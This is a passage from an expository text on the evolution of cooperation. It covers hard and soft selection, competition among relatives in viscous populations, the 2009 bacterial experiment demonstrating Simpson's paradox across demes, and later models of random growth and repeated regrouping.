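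Soft selection is not the same as crowding inside each habitat, although some authors have equated the two. Ravigné and colleagues show this with a life cycle in which local crowding comes first and differences in survival second. Every habitat then begins selection with a fixed number of individuals, but habitats still differ in output. The three demes in the earlier example of Simpson's paradox follow this order, since they start at equal size and end at unequal sizes.

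### The three demes under each rule

Karlin (1976), in *Population Subdivision and Selection Migration Interaction*, followed Christiansen in writing the difference as a rule for the weights of the demes. Let u_i be the fraction of the next generation that comes from deme i, and let x_i′ be the share of cooperators in that deme after growth. The next generation's overall share is then

X′ = u_1x_1′ + u_2x_2′ + … + u_Dx_D′

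where D is the number of demes. If the demes start at equal size, the weights are

- under hard selection: u_i = G_i / (G_1 + G_2 + … + G_D)
- under soft selection: u_i = 1/D

In the example, the growth factors G_i are 4.5, 3 and 1.5.

| | Share of cooperators after growth | Weight under hard selection | Weight under soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deme 1 | 0.70 | ½ | ⅓ |
| Deme 2 | 0.45 | ⅓ | ⅓ |
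| Deme 3 | 0.20 | ⅙ | ⅓ |
| Overall share | | 0.533 | 0.45 |

Suppose the next generation has room for 300 individuals, the same number as at the start, when 150 were cooperators. If all 900 descendants mix and a random 300 survive, about 160 of the survivors are cooperators. If the demes grow as before but crowding reduces each to 100 before they mix, about 70, 45 and 20 cooperators survive in the three demes, or 135 in all.

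Under soft selection cooperators lose whatever numbers one chooses. With equal weights, the change in the overall share is simply the average of the changes within the demes:

ΔX = (Δx_1 + Δx_2 + … + Δx_D) / D

The growth factors have dropped out. The share of cooperators falls in every mixed deme and stays the same in every pure one, so the overall share falls if even one deme is mixed. Wade (1985), in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, expressed this using the Price equation, where soft selection sets the between-deme part to zero by assumption, even if fitness within each deme depends on its composition. Wade noted that most models of kin selection implicitly assume hard selection.

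Under soft selection, sorting cooperators into separate demes does not help them either. If half of the demes contained only cooperators and half only defectors, hard selection would favour the cooperators as strongly as possible, while soft selection would leave their share unchanged. In the simplified haystack model, soft selection removes the bonus for pure cooperator demes, and the share of cooperators falls from X to X² in each cycle, from 0.50 to 0.25 and then to about 0.06. Any trait that does more for its bearer than for each of its neighbours, such as greedy feeding, spreads under soft selection. *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs* (Moawad, Abbara and colleagues, 2023) describes selection in its model as essentially soft, and natural selection does not favour cooperators in that model.

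In the laboratory, the regime can depend on how the experimenter measures out each culture. Gallet, Froissart and Ravigné (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of the impact of hard and soft selection regimes*, grew two strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, each resistant to a different antibiotic, in pairs of tubes. One tube contained a trace of the first antibiotic and the other a trace of the second. After each round of growth, they mixed the two cultures and restarted both tubes from the mixture. For hard selection, they took the same volume from each tube, so the denser culture supplied more cells. For soft selection, they took ten million cells from each.

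In one pair, the tube that favoured the first strain held 25 times as much sugar as the tube that favoured the second. The second strain fell from half the population to 0.2% after five rounds of hard selection, but still made up 28% after five rounds of soft selection. Soft selection protected the second strain by preventing the richer tube from contributing more than the poorer one. Neither strain was a cooperator, but soft selection deprives cooperators of their gain in the same way.

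Some experiments are harder to classify as soft or hard selection. Abbara, Pagani and colleagues (2024), in *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs*, looked at another team's experiment, in which resistant bacteria spread among four connected cultures. They judged it closer to hard selection because the experimenters diluted every culture by the same factor, even though the cultures had reached different densities.

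### Between hard and soft

Hard and soft selection can also act together. *Ecological rigidity and the hardness of selection in the wild* (2020) notes that biologists know little about their relative importance in nature. Kisdi (2001) discusses earlier work by De Meeûs and Goudet on mixtures of the two in varied environments.

For cooperators, a simple version of the mixed case has one extra number. Let a fraction h of the next generation come from the demes in proportion to their size, and let the rest come from them equally. The weight of deme i is then

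u_i = h × G_i / (G_1 + … + G_D) + (1 − h) / D

and the overall share lies between the results for pure hard and pure soft selection. In the three-deme example it is

X′ = 0.533h + 0.45(1 − h) = 0.45 + 0.0833h

The cooperators' starting share was 0.50, so it rises only if h is greater than 0.05/0.0833, or 0.6. If half of the next generation comes from the demes in proportion to size (h = 0.5), the cooperators' share falls to 0.492. If four fifths does (h = 0.8), their share rises to 0.517.

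The threshold of 0.6 is specific to this example. It equals the loss within demes, five percentage points, divided by the 8.3 points that unequal growth can add under fully hard selection. If cooperators lost only two points in each deme, h would only have to exceed 0.24. If the growth factors were 3.9, 3 and 2.1, cooperators would just break even under fully hard selection, and any soft component would make them decline.

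### Relatives that compete for the same places

Such a mixture arises when some offspring stay where they were born and others leave. Those that leave spread a productive deme's genes to the rest of the population, while those that stay compete for a limited number of places. Staying also has an advantage for cooperators, because neighbours are then often relatives, and by Hamilton's rule a costly act can spread if rb > c. One might therefore expect limited dispersal to favour cooperation even among animals or microbes that cannot recognise their kin.

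Two papers from 1992 showed why this expectation can fail. Peter Taylor's *Altruism in viscous populations* treated the problem mathematically, and Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin's *Can altruism evolve in purely viscous populations?* simulated it. A population is viscous if its members disperse little. Taylor found that the harm of competing with relatives exactly cancels the benefit of having them as neighbours.

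In an example with invented numbers, there are many demes, each with places for four adults. The adults reproduce asexually and then die. Each has many offspring, 20% of which move to other demes at random. The offspring in each deme then compete on equal terms for its four places. Cooperating leaves an adult with 1 fewer offspring and gives the other three adults in its deme 6 more in total. The calculation weights each offspring gained or lost by its relatedness to the cooperator.

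1. *How related are companions?* Two adults in a deme were both born there with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If so, they have the same mother with probability ¼, and otherwise their mothers were themselves companions. Relatedness therefore settles where r = 0.64 × (¼ + ¾r), which gives r = 0.31.
2. *What does helping achieve?* The companions' 6 extra offspring count for 6 × 0.31 = 1.85, and the cooperator's own loss counts for 1. So far the cooperator is ahead by 0.85, as Hamilton's rule suggests.
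3. *Whom do the extra offspring displace?* The deme has 5 more offspring than it would otherwise have had, and 4 of them stay. There are still only four places, so the 4 extra competitors cost the others 4 competitors' worth of chances. Since 80% of the offspring competing there were born there, 3.2 of the 4 are local. The other losses fall on strangers.
4. *How related are the displaced locals?* A local offspring is the cooperator's own with probability ¼ and a companion's otherwise, so its average relatedness to the cooperator is ¼ + ¾ × 0.31 = 0.48. Displacing 3.2 of them costs 3.2 × 0.48 = 1.54.

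The total is −1 + 1.85 − 1.54 = −0.69, so cooperation declines. A larger benefit does not change the total. If the companions had 20 more offspring instead of 6, the gain would be 6.15 and the loss from displacement 5.85, and the total would still be −0.69.

The algebra shows why. Let d be the fraction of offspring that leave and R the average relatedness of a cooperator to the offspring born in its deme, which is 0.48 in the example. Companions are related only if both were born at home, so r = (1 − d)²R. An extra offspring displaces a local one only if it stays and its rival has stayed too, which brings in (1 − d)² again. The cost of displacement is therefore (b − c)(1 − d)²R, or simply (b − c)r, and the total becomes

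−c + rb − r(b − c) = −c(1 − r)

Less dispersal raises r, but it increases competition among relatives to exactly the same degree. If the cooperator shares equally in the benefit, the total is (1 − r)(b/n − c), where n is the number of adults in the deme. Cooperators then gain when b/n > c, the same condition as in Hamilton's randomly formed groups.

Calculating with the weights of the demes gives the same answer. When 20% of offspring leave, a deme that is 1% more productive than average fills only about 0.36% more places in the next generation, because its extra offspring partly displace one another. In effect, h is 1 − (1 − d)², or 0.36. Limited dispersal nearly doubles the variance between demes compared with random founding, but the fall in h more than offsets this, so the between-deme gain is only 69% of its size under random founding. The loss within demes also shrinks to 69%, because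 the demes are less mixed. Since the gain and loss shrink by the same proportion, cooperators still decline, but more slowly.

*Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (Lessard, 2024) treats such cases more generally. A game in a subdivided population can behave like a game in a single well-mixed population with altered payoffs. These payoffs depend on how often interacting individuals share ancestry and how often competitors do. Lessard also found that they are almost the same under hard and soft selection if migration is not too strong.

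Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin found a similar obstacle in their simulation, where offspring always settled close to their parents. Altruists formed patches of close relatives, but their extra offspring could not reach distant parts of the population, and selfish neighbours easily invaded the patches.

### What breaks the cancellation

The exact balance requires that offspring disperse singly and that the number of places is fixed. Suppose instead that offspring disperse in groups. Each new deme takes 80% of its members from one old deme and the rest from the whole population, and old demes found new ones in proportion to their output. Companions still have a relatedness of r = 0.31, but the extra offspring now compete with the whole population. The loss of 1.54 from displacement disappears, and the total changes from −0.69 to +0.85. Hamilton's rule then holds with r as the relatedness of companions.

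Competition within a deme is weaker if the deme can expand. If it has room for half of the extra offspring that stay, so that this half displaces no one, the loss from displacement falls to 0.77 and the total rises to about +0.08, assuming that relatedness does not change. Cooperators in this example break even when the deme has room for 45% of the extra offspring that stay. This expansion is similar to Maynard Smith and Hoekstra's assumption that the better type can reach a higher population limit in crowded habitats.

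A third possibility is to separate the two processes in time, as the haystack model does. Wilson, Pollock and Dugatkin contrasted their purely viscous population with models in which a period of local growth alternates with mixing across the whole population. During growth, cooperators mostly help relatives. After mixing, the descendants of productive demes compete with everyone, so demes are under hard selection. But complete mixing also scatters relatives, so cooperation again depends on each new deme having few founders.

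## 2009: the effect produced in bacteria

In January 2009, Chuang and colleagues at Rockefeller University reported in *Science* that they had put bacteria through the cycle described in these models. They started each deme in a plastic well with few founders, let the demes grow separately, and then mixed them all together. They found that the cooperators' share of the whole population rose, even though it fell within the demes that contained both cooperators and non-cooperators. The experiment used up to 288 demes at a time.

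### Two strains and a shared signal

Both strains were *Escherichia coli* and were genetically identical apart from the engineered parts. The cooperators, or producers, constantly make an autoinducer, a small signaling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. Many bacteria use such molecules to sense how crowded they are. The team rewired the cells so that the molecule switches on a gene for resistance to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Any cell that takes up enough of it can grow in the antibiotic. The defectors, or non-producers, have the same resistance gene and respond to the same signal, but do not make it.

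Producers grow more slowly than nonproducers because they use resources to make both the signal and a green fluorescent protein, which lets an instrument called a flow cytometer count the two types cell by cell. The measured difference in growth therefore includes the effect of making the protein. The signal benefits every cell in the culture, but with so many cells present, a producer gains little from its own contribution.

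The team first checked that the signal molecule worked as a shared benefit. Producers' growth in the antibiotic depended on the density of their culture. This dependence disappeared when the team added a synthetic version of the signal, so the supply of signal had been limiting growth. Pure non-producers grew more slowly than pure producers from the same starting density, but they grew faster when given either the synthetic signal or medium from a producer culture with the cells removed.

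Many natural bacteria also share useful products, but Chuang and colleagues saw two difficulties in using them. It is hard to measure how natural groups differ in composition, and evolution may already have given producers a genetic background that keeps non-producers from spreading. Engineered strains have no such history, and they also let an experimenter adjust the cost and the benefit, as the same team did in *Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system* (2010).

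The design also excluded a simpler explanation for how producers survive, one that applies to yeast. Some yeast cells make an enzyme that splits table sugar into sugars they can eat, but most of these sugars diffuse to neighbouring cells. Cavaliere, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation in microbial communities and their biotechnological applications*, explain that the producers keep a little for themselves, which is enough to let them outgrow non-producers when producers are scarce. Both types can then coexist in a single well-mixed culture. The *E. coli* producers had no such advantage at any starting share, so a rise in their overall share had to come from differences between demes.

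### Ten mixtures pooled

For the first test, the team mixed the strains in 12 proportions, from 0% to 100% producers in steps of ten percentage points, plus 95%. The mixtures first grew without antibiotic. The team then diluted each one a hundredfold into medium containing chloramphenicol and left it at 30°C for 12 to 13 hours. They ran 21 such trials.

Non-producers outgrew producers whatever the starting mixture. Where producers were very rare, their share hardly changed, but only because those cultures barely grew. Cultures that started with a larger share of producers ended up larger, with a correlation of 0.988 between starting share and final size, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

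To measure the overall change directly, the team combined equal volumes of the ten cultures that contained both types and counted the cells. In 19 trials (they had not taken this measurement in the first two), the overall share of producers rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points. The standard deviation was 1.1 percentage points, so the gain was nearly the same each time. It also agreed with the team's calculation from the separate cultures. Leaving out the pure cultures made the test harder for producers, since a pure producer culture grows well and has no non-producers to outcompete the producers.

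Combining equal volumes amounts to hard selection. If the team had taken equal numbers of cells from each culture instead, producers would have lost.

The experimenters had also made the ten cultures very different. If all ten were equally large at the start, producers made up 54.5% of the total, and the variance in their share across cultures was 0.078, nearly twice that in the three-deme example. Under Hamilton's formula for random founding, chance alone would produce this much variance only if each deme began with about three cells.

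### Founding by chance

The second test left the composition of each deme to chance. The team diluted a half-and-half mixture so strongly that each well received only a few cells, and spread it over three 96-well plates. The number of founders in each well, called the bottleneck size, B, followed a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent, randomly scattered items land in each of many equal spaces. If the mean number of founders is λ, a fraction e^(−λ) of the wells get no cells, so the team estimated λ by counting the empty wells.

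The same distribution gives the number of wells that contain only producers. A well receives no non-producers with probability e^(−λ(1 − X)), but some of these wells are simply empty. Subtracting the empty ones leaves

fraction of wells with only producers = e^(−λ(1 − X)) − e^(−λ)

The team tried five values of λ. For a half-and-half mixture, one can calculate what each should produce:

| Mean founders per well | Empty wells | Wells with one type only | Wells with both types | Variance of deme shares (occupied wells) |
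|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 9% | 42% | 49% | 0.128 |
| 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 83% | 0.068 |
| 9.6 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 0.030 |
| 19.2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.014 |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.001 |

The founders first multiplied without antibiotic, so a well that began with a single producer grew into a culture made up entirely of producers. The team then diluted the cultures a hundredfold into chloramphenicol, waited 12 hours, pooled all 288 wells and measured the overall share of producers. This share rose in a single round when λ was small enough. With 200 founders per well, the demes are nearly identical, so the variation between them does little to offset the non-producers' advantage within each deme.

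The team then repeated the cycle, this time starting with 10% producers and a mean of 2 to 3 founders per well. After each round, they pooled the wells, diluted the mixture and distributed it over new plates. After five rounds, producers made up more than 95% of the population.

Producers could spread from a low share here partly because some wells had only one founder. In the simplified haystack model, every deme has two founders, so a rare cooperator nearly always shares its deme with a defector. With 10% producers and a mean of 2.5 founders, about 7 of the 288 wells should contain only producers, and about 6 of those 7 should have started from a single cell. Around 57 more should contain both types. A single plate would have only about two pure producer wells, so one more or fewer makes a large difference. Chuang and colleagues found that the three plates differed more in the early rounds,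 as they had expected when producers were rare.

Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation*, studied an extreme case of the dependence on pure wells. They engineered *E. coli* cooperators that die releasing a substance that helps surrounding cells withstand an antibiotic. In their simplest model, cooperators leave no descendants in mixed wells, and pure cheater wells die out. A mixed well yields as many cheaters as a pure cooperator well yields cooperators. Starting from equal numbers, cooperators increase their share only if pure cooperator wells outnumber mixed ones, which by the Poisson formula requires a mean of fewer than 2 ln 2 (about 1.4) founders per well.

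Wen and colleagues also ran the cycle in the laboratory, with robots handling the plates. Wells with only a few founders fill at very different speeds, so the robots diluted the cultures to the same density before adding the antibiotic. Cooperators persisted when wells had about one or two founders. A stronger antibiotic dose helped cooperators because it reduced what cheaters gained in the mixed wells. In the 2009 system, cooperation was much less of a disadvantage, and producers had already increased their overall share in the first test without any pure wells.

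### When to pool

Chuang and colleagues pointed out that the result depended on timing as well as on enough variance between demes. If the cultures reach stationary phase, when growth stops, a culture that began with 20% producers ends up about as large as one that began with 80%, and the paradox disappears.

In an invented example, two cultures of equal size start with 80% and 20% producers, and each can grow a hundredfold. The first doubles every 1.5 hours and the second every 3 hours. If the share of producers within each culture stayed constant, the overall share would rise from 50% to 60% after 3 hours and to 73% after 9, when the first culture has grown 64-fold and the second 8-fold. The first stops growing after 10 hours, but the second continues until hour 20. By then both have grown a hundredfold, and the overall share would be back at 50%. Because the share of producers in fact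 falls within each culture, the final overall share is below 50%.

Cultures with many producers can lose their growth advantage even before food runs out. In *Cooperation in Microbial Populations*, Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues (2019) explain how this happens with a shared molecule that helps bacteria take up iron. The molecule accumulates in every culture, and above a certain concentration, more of it no longer speeds up growth. Cultures with many producers reach that concentration first, but the others follow. If producers make the molecule quickly compared with how fast cells divide, even a few producers soon supply enough, and cultures with many producers keep their advantage only briefly.

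### What the experimenters supplied

The experiment shows that the reversal happens in living cells that grow more slowly because they cooperate, and that chance can produce the necessary differences between demes. It is weaker evidence about nature, because the experimenters controlled the cycle by splitting the population into wells, deciding when to end growth and mixing everything completely. *Simpson's Paradox, Cooperation and Individuality in Bacterial Biofilms* (2015) noted that researchers had demonstrated the paradox in artificially constructed groups but not yet in a natural population.

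Some parts of the cycle have natural counterparts. Cremer and colleagues mention ocean bacteria that feed on sinking flakes of organic matter and gut bacteria that feed on particles of fibre. New flakes and particles keep arriving, and sometimes only one or a few cells colonise them, so small founding groups may be common. It is less clear whether the descendants of these groups then mix as thoroughly as the contents of 288 wells in one tube. If many settle close to where they grew up, competition among relatives can cancel the cooperators' gain.

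The timing may also be less favourable outside the laboratory. The 2009 team stopped growth after 12 or 13 hours, when the cultures still differed in size. Cremer and colleagues note that some bacteria living in biofilms, which are dense layers of cells on a surface, disperse in response to the number of cells around them and the supply of nutrients. If such cells leave only when food runs out, the slower-growing groups may already have caught up in size.

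Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, objected that the variance in the 2009 experiment came from dilution imposed from outside. They proposed that non-producers can cause a similar dilution themselves. In their version of the *E. coli* system, the signal protects cells from gentamicin, an antibiotic that kills them, whereas the chloramphenicol in the earlier experiment only inhibited growth. When non-producers become too common, the antibiotic kills most of the population. The survivors are so sparse that new demes have few founders, and some demes contain only producers.

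The team tested this with populations that started with 20% producers. The population shrank more at the higher of two gentamicin doses. When the team distributed a population at this lower density over new wells, the wells contained very few cells, and many producers were alone or with other producers. Wells with only producers then recovered much better than wells with only non-producers.

The experiment replaced only part of what the 2009 team had imposed. The collapse determined how few founders each well would get, but the experimenters still divided the population into wells and chose when to add the antibiotic. They followed some complete sets of wells through the second round, but otherwise inferred the recovery of producers from many pure cultures. Biological complications included gentamicin-resistant mutants, which sometimes rescued non-producers, and cells that had temporarily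 stopped growing, which could survive the drug without any signal. Both effects mattered less when the collapse was severe, which is also when the mechanism works best.

Another limit concerns how widely the benefit spreads. In a well-mixed culture, producers and non-producers have equal access to the signal, and the deme ends exactly at the wall of the well. According to the 2015 work on biofilms, this may not hold for bacteria attached to a surface, where a cell benefits only if enough of the shared substance reaches it. The group that shares the benefit can therefore change as the biofilm grows, and it may not match a visible clump of cells.

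The team did not follow the population beyond five rounds or add new non-producers to it, so the experiment also does not show what happens over longer periods. The rise in producers from 10% to more than 95% does suggest that non-producers would do badly under this cycle even when rare.

It does not matter to people who cultivate bacteria that the regrouping is artificial. Many industrial processes rely on enzymes that cells release, such as those that break down cellulose to make fuel. Mutants that do not produce the enzymes can take over the tank. Cavaliere and colleagues suggest that dividing such a community into subpopulations and later merging them could make it more resistant to these mutants.

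## 2010 to 2015: models of random growth and repeated regrouping

In the bacterial experiment, the demes differed because chance had given them different founders. Chance also acts after founding, because the order in which cells divide matters a great deal while a deme holds only a few of them. Anna Melbinger, Jonas Cremer and Erwin Frey, physicists in Munich, built a series of models to find out how much this randomness during growth helps cooperators. They then asked what happens when demes repeatedly grow, merge and form again.

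### Births and deaths in place of a fixed population

Models in evolutionary game theory usually follow the shares of the types and treat the size of the population as fixed or irrelevant. Models in ecology follow the size and ignore the types. Melbinger, Cremer and Frey (2010), in *Evolutionary game theory in growing populations*, joined the two by letting individuals reproduce and die at random, independently of one another, at rates that depend on the state of their deme. If x is the deme's share of cooperators and N its size, the rates per individual are

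- births, for a cooperator: (1 + px) × [1 + w(bx − c)]
- births, for a defector: (1 + px) × [1 + wbx]
- deaths, for either: N/K

The factor 1 + px is the same for both types, and p measures how much cooperation speeds up the growth of the whole deme. The factor in square brackets differs between the types and contains the payoff from the prisoner's dilemma, scaled by the selection strength w, which sets how strongly payoffs affect growth. Because b appears in both brackets, a defector's advantage is wc regardless of the benefit b. Cooperative demes therefore grow faster almost entirely because of p.

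Deaths become more frequent as the deme fills, and growth stops when births and deaths balance, at a size of about K(1 + px). Cooperation therefore increases a deme's final size as well as its growth rate. With p = 10, a deme of pure cooperators ends up about eleven times as large as one of pure defectors.

If one ignores chance and follows only the average rates, the model reduces to two equations:

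dx/dt = −wc(1 + px) x(1 − x)

dN/dt = [(1 + px)(1 + w(b − c)x) − N/K] N

They are coupled because the share of cooperators determines how fast the deme grows and how large it can get. The common factor also appears in the equation for the share, because defectors gain on cooperators only through births, and a fast-growing deme has more births.

By these equations, a deme that starts small and half cooperative grows towards a ceiling of about 600 when K = 100. As defectors slowly take over, the ceiling falls and the deme shrinks to 100. Simulations with random births and deaths show the same overshoot, but in them the share of cooperators, averaged over many demes, first rises. Under the equations the share can only fall, because the right-hand side of the first equation is never positive.

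### Why luck favours cooperators

With the values from the 2010 simulations (b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.05 and p = 10), a cooperator in a deme of two cooperators and two defectors reproduces at a rate of 6.15 and a defector at 6.45. If all demes start with this composition, the first birth in each is therefore almost equally likely to be of either type.

An extra cooperator raises the deme's share to 0.6 and its common growth factor to 7. An extra defector lowers the share to 0.4 and the factor to 5. Suppose both demes then grow for another fifth of a time unit at these rates, with no further luck and no deaths. (In one unit, an uncrowded deme of pure defectors grows 2.7-fold.)

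| First birth | Cooperators | Defectors | Deme share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperator | 3 → 12.9 | 2 → 9.2 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| A defector | 2 → 5.5 | 3 → 8.7 | 0.40 → 0.39 |
| Both demes together | 5 → 18.4 | 5 → 17.9 | 0.50 → 0.507 |

Defectors outgrow cooperators in both demes, and the unweighted average of their cooperator shares falls from 0.50 to 0.486. The overall cooperator share still rises, because the deme that gained a cooperator by chance has grown to 1.5 times the size of the other. A chance gain and a chance loss were equally likely and equally large, but growth gives the gain more weight in the overall share than the loss. The averaged equations miss this effect because they describe a deme without such chance changes.

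The effect is a Simpson's paradox among demes that start out identical. Random growth is necessary only in this case. When demes differ at founding, as in the 2009 experiment, the overall share of cooperators can rise even if each deme follows the deterministic equations exactly. The rise in Melbinger and colleagues' model also depends on hard selection, because they weighted each deme by its size when averaging.

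They simulated 10,000 demes for each founding size (2, 4 and 12), all starting half cooperative with K = 100. The overall share of cooperators rose for a time, most with 2 founders and least with 12, and then fell below its starting value.

The Pólya urn, a classic process in probability, shows why the number of founders matters so much. One repeatedly draws a marble at random from an urn of two colours and puts it back with another of the same colour. As Cremer and colleagues explain in their 2019 review, a deme grows in the same way if one leaves out selection and deaths. Each new marble changes the mixture less than the one before, so the composition settles at a different value in each urn, rather than one colour's lead growing until the other has all but vanished.

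If the urn starts with B marbles, of which a share x₀ are red, the variance of the final share is x₀(1 − x₀)/(B + 1). Half of this variance arises while the urn first doubles in size, and a quarter arises during the next doubling. For demes that start half cooperative, the variance is 0.083 with 2 founders, 0.050 with 4 and 0.019 with 12.

Random founding gives almost the same variance, X(1 − X)/B by Hamilton's formula. If demes have random founders and also grow at random, the combined variance is 2X(1 − X)/(B + 1), nearly double the variance from random founding alone. Random growth therefore adds to the earlier models, although it needs the same small demes to work. Ribière and colleagues also found in their simulations that random growth helps cooperators further.

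The overall share of cooperators stops rising because few new differences arise between demes while selection continues within them. In a deme of several hundred, one more birth hardly changes the share of cooperators. Cooperative demes reach their maximum size and stop outgrowing the others, but defectors keep gaining inside every mixed deme as long as individuals die and are replaced.

That last condition need not hold for bacteria, which often stop dividing when food runs out. Cremer, Melbinger and Frey (2011), in *Evolutionary and Population Dynamics*, compared populations that balance births and deaths at their maximum size with populations that become dormant at that size. The rise in cooperation is temporary when births and deaths balance, but it can become permanent with dormancy because defectors gain nothing once reproduction stops. This still requires cooperative demes to stop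 growing at a larger size than the others.

### How many founders are too many

For a given strength of selection, there is a founding size above which the overall share never rises at all. Melbinger and colleagues calculated it by following the random deviations from the average course of growth, but the Price equation leads to the same place more quickly. A deme's growth rate rises by p for each unit of x, so the gain between demes is p times the variance. If the variance is about x₀(1 − x₀)/B and c = 1, then early in growth

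- between demes: p × x₀(1 − x₀)/B
- within demes: −w(1 + px₀) × x₀(1 − x₀)

and the overall share rises if

**w × B < p/(1 + px₀)**

With p = 10 and a starting share of 0.5, the right-hand side is 10/6, or 1.67. At w = 0.05 this allows up to about 33 founders. The three simulated founding sizes give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 for w × B, all well below the limit. The limit is higher when cooperators are rarer, since at a starting share of 0.1 the right-hand side is 5. Near the boundary, the time cooperators spend above their starting share drops steeply from a definite value to zero, rather than shrinking gradually.

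The formula is an approximation for weak selection (w small compared with p), founding sizes that are not too small, and demes that start far below their ceiling, so that deaths hardly matter. It also counts only the chance differences that arise in the first generation. The 2011 paper uses 2B instead of B, which would lower the limit in the example from 33 founders to about 17. Counting only the variance that a Pólya urn builds up in its first doubling gives the same factor of two. The boundary is therefore a rough guide to the number of founders, good to within a factor of about two.

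*The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* (2022) describes a related effect in a single population that has reached its carrying capacity. Small random departures from that size, each followed by a quick return, increase the share of cooperators, although cooperators are always at a disadvantage in models with a constant population size.

### Two ways to gain from a cycle

In *Growth dynamics and the evolution of cooperation in microbial populations*, Cremer, Melbinger and Frey (2012) tested whether repeated merging can make the temporary rise last by applying the cycle of the 2009 experiment to the random-growth model. The number of founders per deme again follows a Poisson distribution with mean B, and the demes grow for a time T before they merge.

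Within a single growth phase, with w = 0.1 and p = 10, the change in the overall share of cooperators depended on the number of founders per deme. With 30 founders, the share fell from the start. With 6, it rose and later fell below its starting value. With 4, it stayed above that value permanently. The faster growth of cooperative demes cannot explain the last case, because demes no longer differ in growth rate long after growth has ended. Cremer and colleagues therefore separated two mechanisms.

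In the *group-growth mechanism*, demes with more cooperators grow faster and so contribute a larger share of the population when the demes merge. The demes must differ in composition, but none has to be free of defectors. The mechanism works only while the demes are growing.

In the *group-fixation mechanism*, the demes stay apart until each contains a single type. Defectors take over nearly all the mixed demes. Few demes are made up purely of cooperators, but each of these holds about eleven times as many individuals as a deme of defectors. Most of them were founded by cooperators alone. A mixed deme can also lose its last defector by chance while it is still tiny, but Cremer and colleagues' 2019 review, which considered growth without selection, attributes pure demes to their founding rather than to chance during growth.

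Melbinger, Cremer and Frey (2015), in *The Emergence of Cooperation from a Single Mutant during Microbial Life-Cycles*, give formulas for both mechanisms. For demes that merge early, the initial change in the overall share is proportional to

[p/B − w(1 + pX)] × X(1 − X)

where w is now the fraction by which cooperating slows an individual's reproduction. The bracket is positive under the same condition as the 2010 boundary. Its two terms also have a familiar meaning when cooperators are rare. A lone cooperator among B founders raises its own deme's growth by p/B and pays w. Rare cooperators thus gain under the same condition as weak altruists in Hamilton's random groups.

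For demes that merge very late, let P be the fraction of occupied demes whose founders were all cooperators, and R the final size of a pure cooperator deme divided by that of a pure defector deme. If defectors take over every mixed deme, the next overall share is

X′ = RP / (RP + 1 − P), with P = (e^(BX) − 1)/(e^B − 1)

This is the simplified haystack model with a Poisson number of founders. Suppose that R = 11, demes have 5 founders on average and 60% of the population cooperates. About 13 in every 100 demes then have only cooperators as founders. If a defector deme holds one unit, these 13 demes hold about 143 units and the other 87 hold 87, so the cooperators' share of the population rises to 62%. If that share starts at 50%, fewer than 8 demes in 100 have only cooperators as founders, and the share falls to about 47%.

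### Takeover or coexistence

The two mechanisms lead to different outcomes when the cycle repeats. Under group fixation there is a threshold, because success makes further success easier. The more cooperators there are, the more demes consist of nothing else. In the 2012 simulations with 5 founders and long cycles (T = 20), cooperators that started at 60% took over the whole population, and cooperators that started at 50% died out. The formula puts the threshold between the two, at about 55%. For other founding sizes, with R = 11, it gives the following:

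| Mean founders per deme | Share above which cooperators take over |
|---|---|
| 3 | any share |
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.90 |
| 12 | none |

With a mean of 3 founders per deme, enough demes start from a single cell that even very rare cooperators found pure demes, and the elevenfold yield of these demes makes up for all the cooperators lost elsewhere. Once the mean number of founders exceeds R, cooperators decline whatever their starting frequency. Even when defectors are rare, each one then harms so many cooperators in its deme that the cooperators' share of the population falls.

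With short cycles (T = 2.5) and 5 founders, populations instead converged on the same intermediate share of cooperators, whether they started with 10% or 90%, and stayed near it. Under group growth, the rarer type increases its share.

An example from the supplement to the 2012 paper shows why. A deme's growth factor is 1 + 3x, and we ignore the defectors' advantage for now.

| | Starting shares of two demes | Growth factors | Overall share |
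|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators rare | 0 and ⅓ | 1 and 2 | 0.167 → 0.222 |
| Cooperators common | ⅔ and 1 | 3 and 4 | 0.833 → 0.857 |

In both rows, the share of cooperators differs by 33 percentage points between the two demes. But an extra cooperator doubles a deme's growth if the other members are defectors, and raises it by only a third if they are cooperators. The difference in growth between demes therefore raises the cooperators' share of the whole population by 5.6 percentage points when they are rare and by 2.4 when they are common. Because defectors gain share within demes, the net change in the cooperators' share can be positive while they are rare but negative once they are common.

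In simulated growth phases with 5 founders, after 3.03 time units the share of cooperators had risen in populations that started with 20% cooperators, returned to 50% in those that started there, and fallen in those that started with 80%. If the demes merged at that moment in every cycle, cooperators would settle at about half of the population.

Cycle length and bottleneck size together decide which outcome a population reaches. In 2015 Melbinger and colleagues mapped the possibilities by simulation, with p = 10, K = 100 and cooperators reproducing 10% more slowly than defectors:

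| Outcome after many cycles | Example: founders B, cycle length T |
|---|---|
| Cooperators take over from any share | B = 4, T = 1.5 |
| Both types coexist at one particular share | B = 6, T = 1.8 |
| Coexistence from low shares, takeover from high ones | B = 4, T = 5.5 |
| Takeover above a threshold, extinction below it | B = 5, T = 20 |
| Defectors take over from any share | large B, large T |

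Much of this map follows from the two formulas. When demes merge after a very short time, the cooperators' share rises only if the bracket p/B − w(1 + pX) is positive. With these values and fewer than about 9 founders, the bracket is positive at every share, so frequent merging takes cooperators to 100%. With 20 founders, it turns negative above a share of 0.4, and the two types coexist. Longer cycles give defectors more time inside each deme, which first lowers the share at which the types coexist and then ends coexistence. After that, cooperators can survive only through pure demes, and whether they do depends on the number of founders and the starting share.

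Group growth works with larger founding groups than group fixation does, because demes can still differ in composition when founding groups are too large for pure demes to be common. However, it requires more exact timing. Group fixation has no deadline, but it requires very few founders, cooperators that are already common, and demes that persist for many generations while their sizes still depend on their composition.

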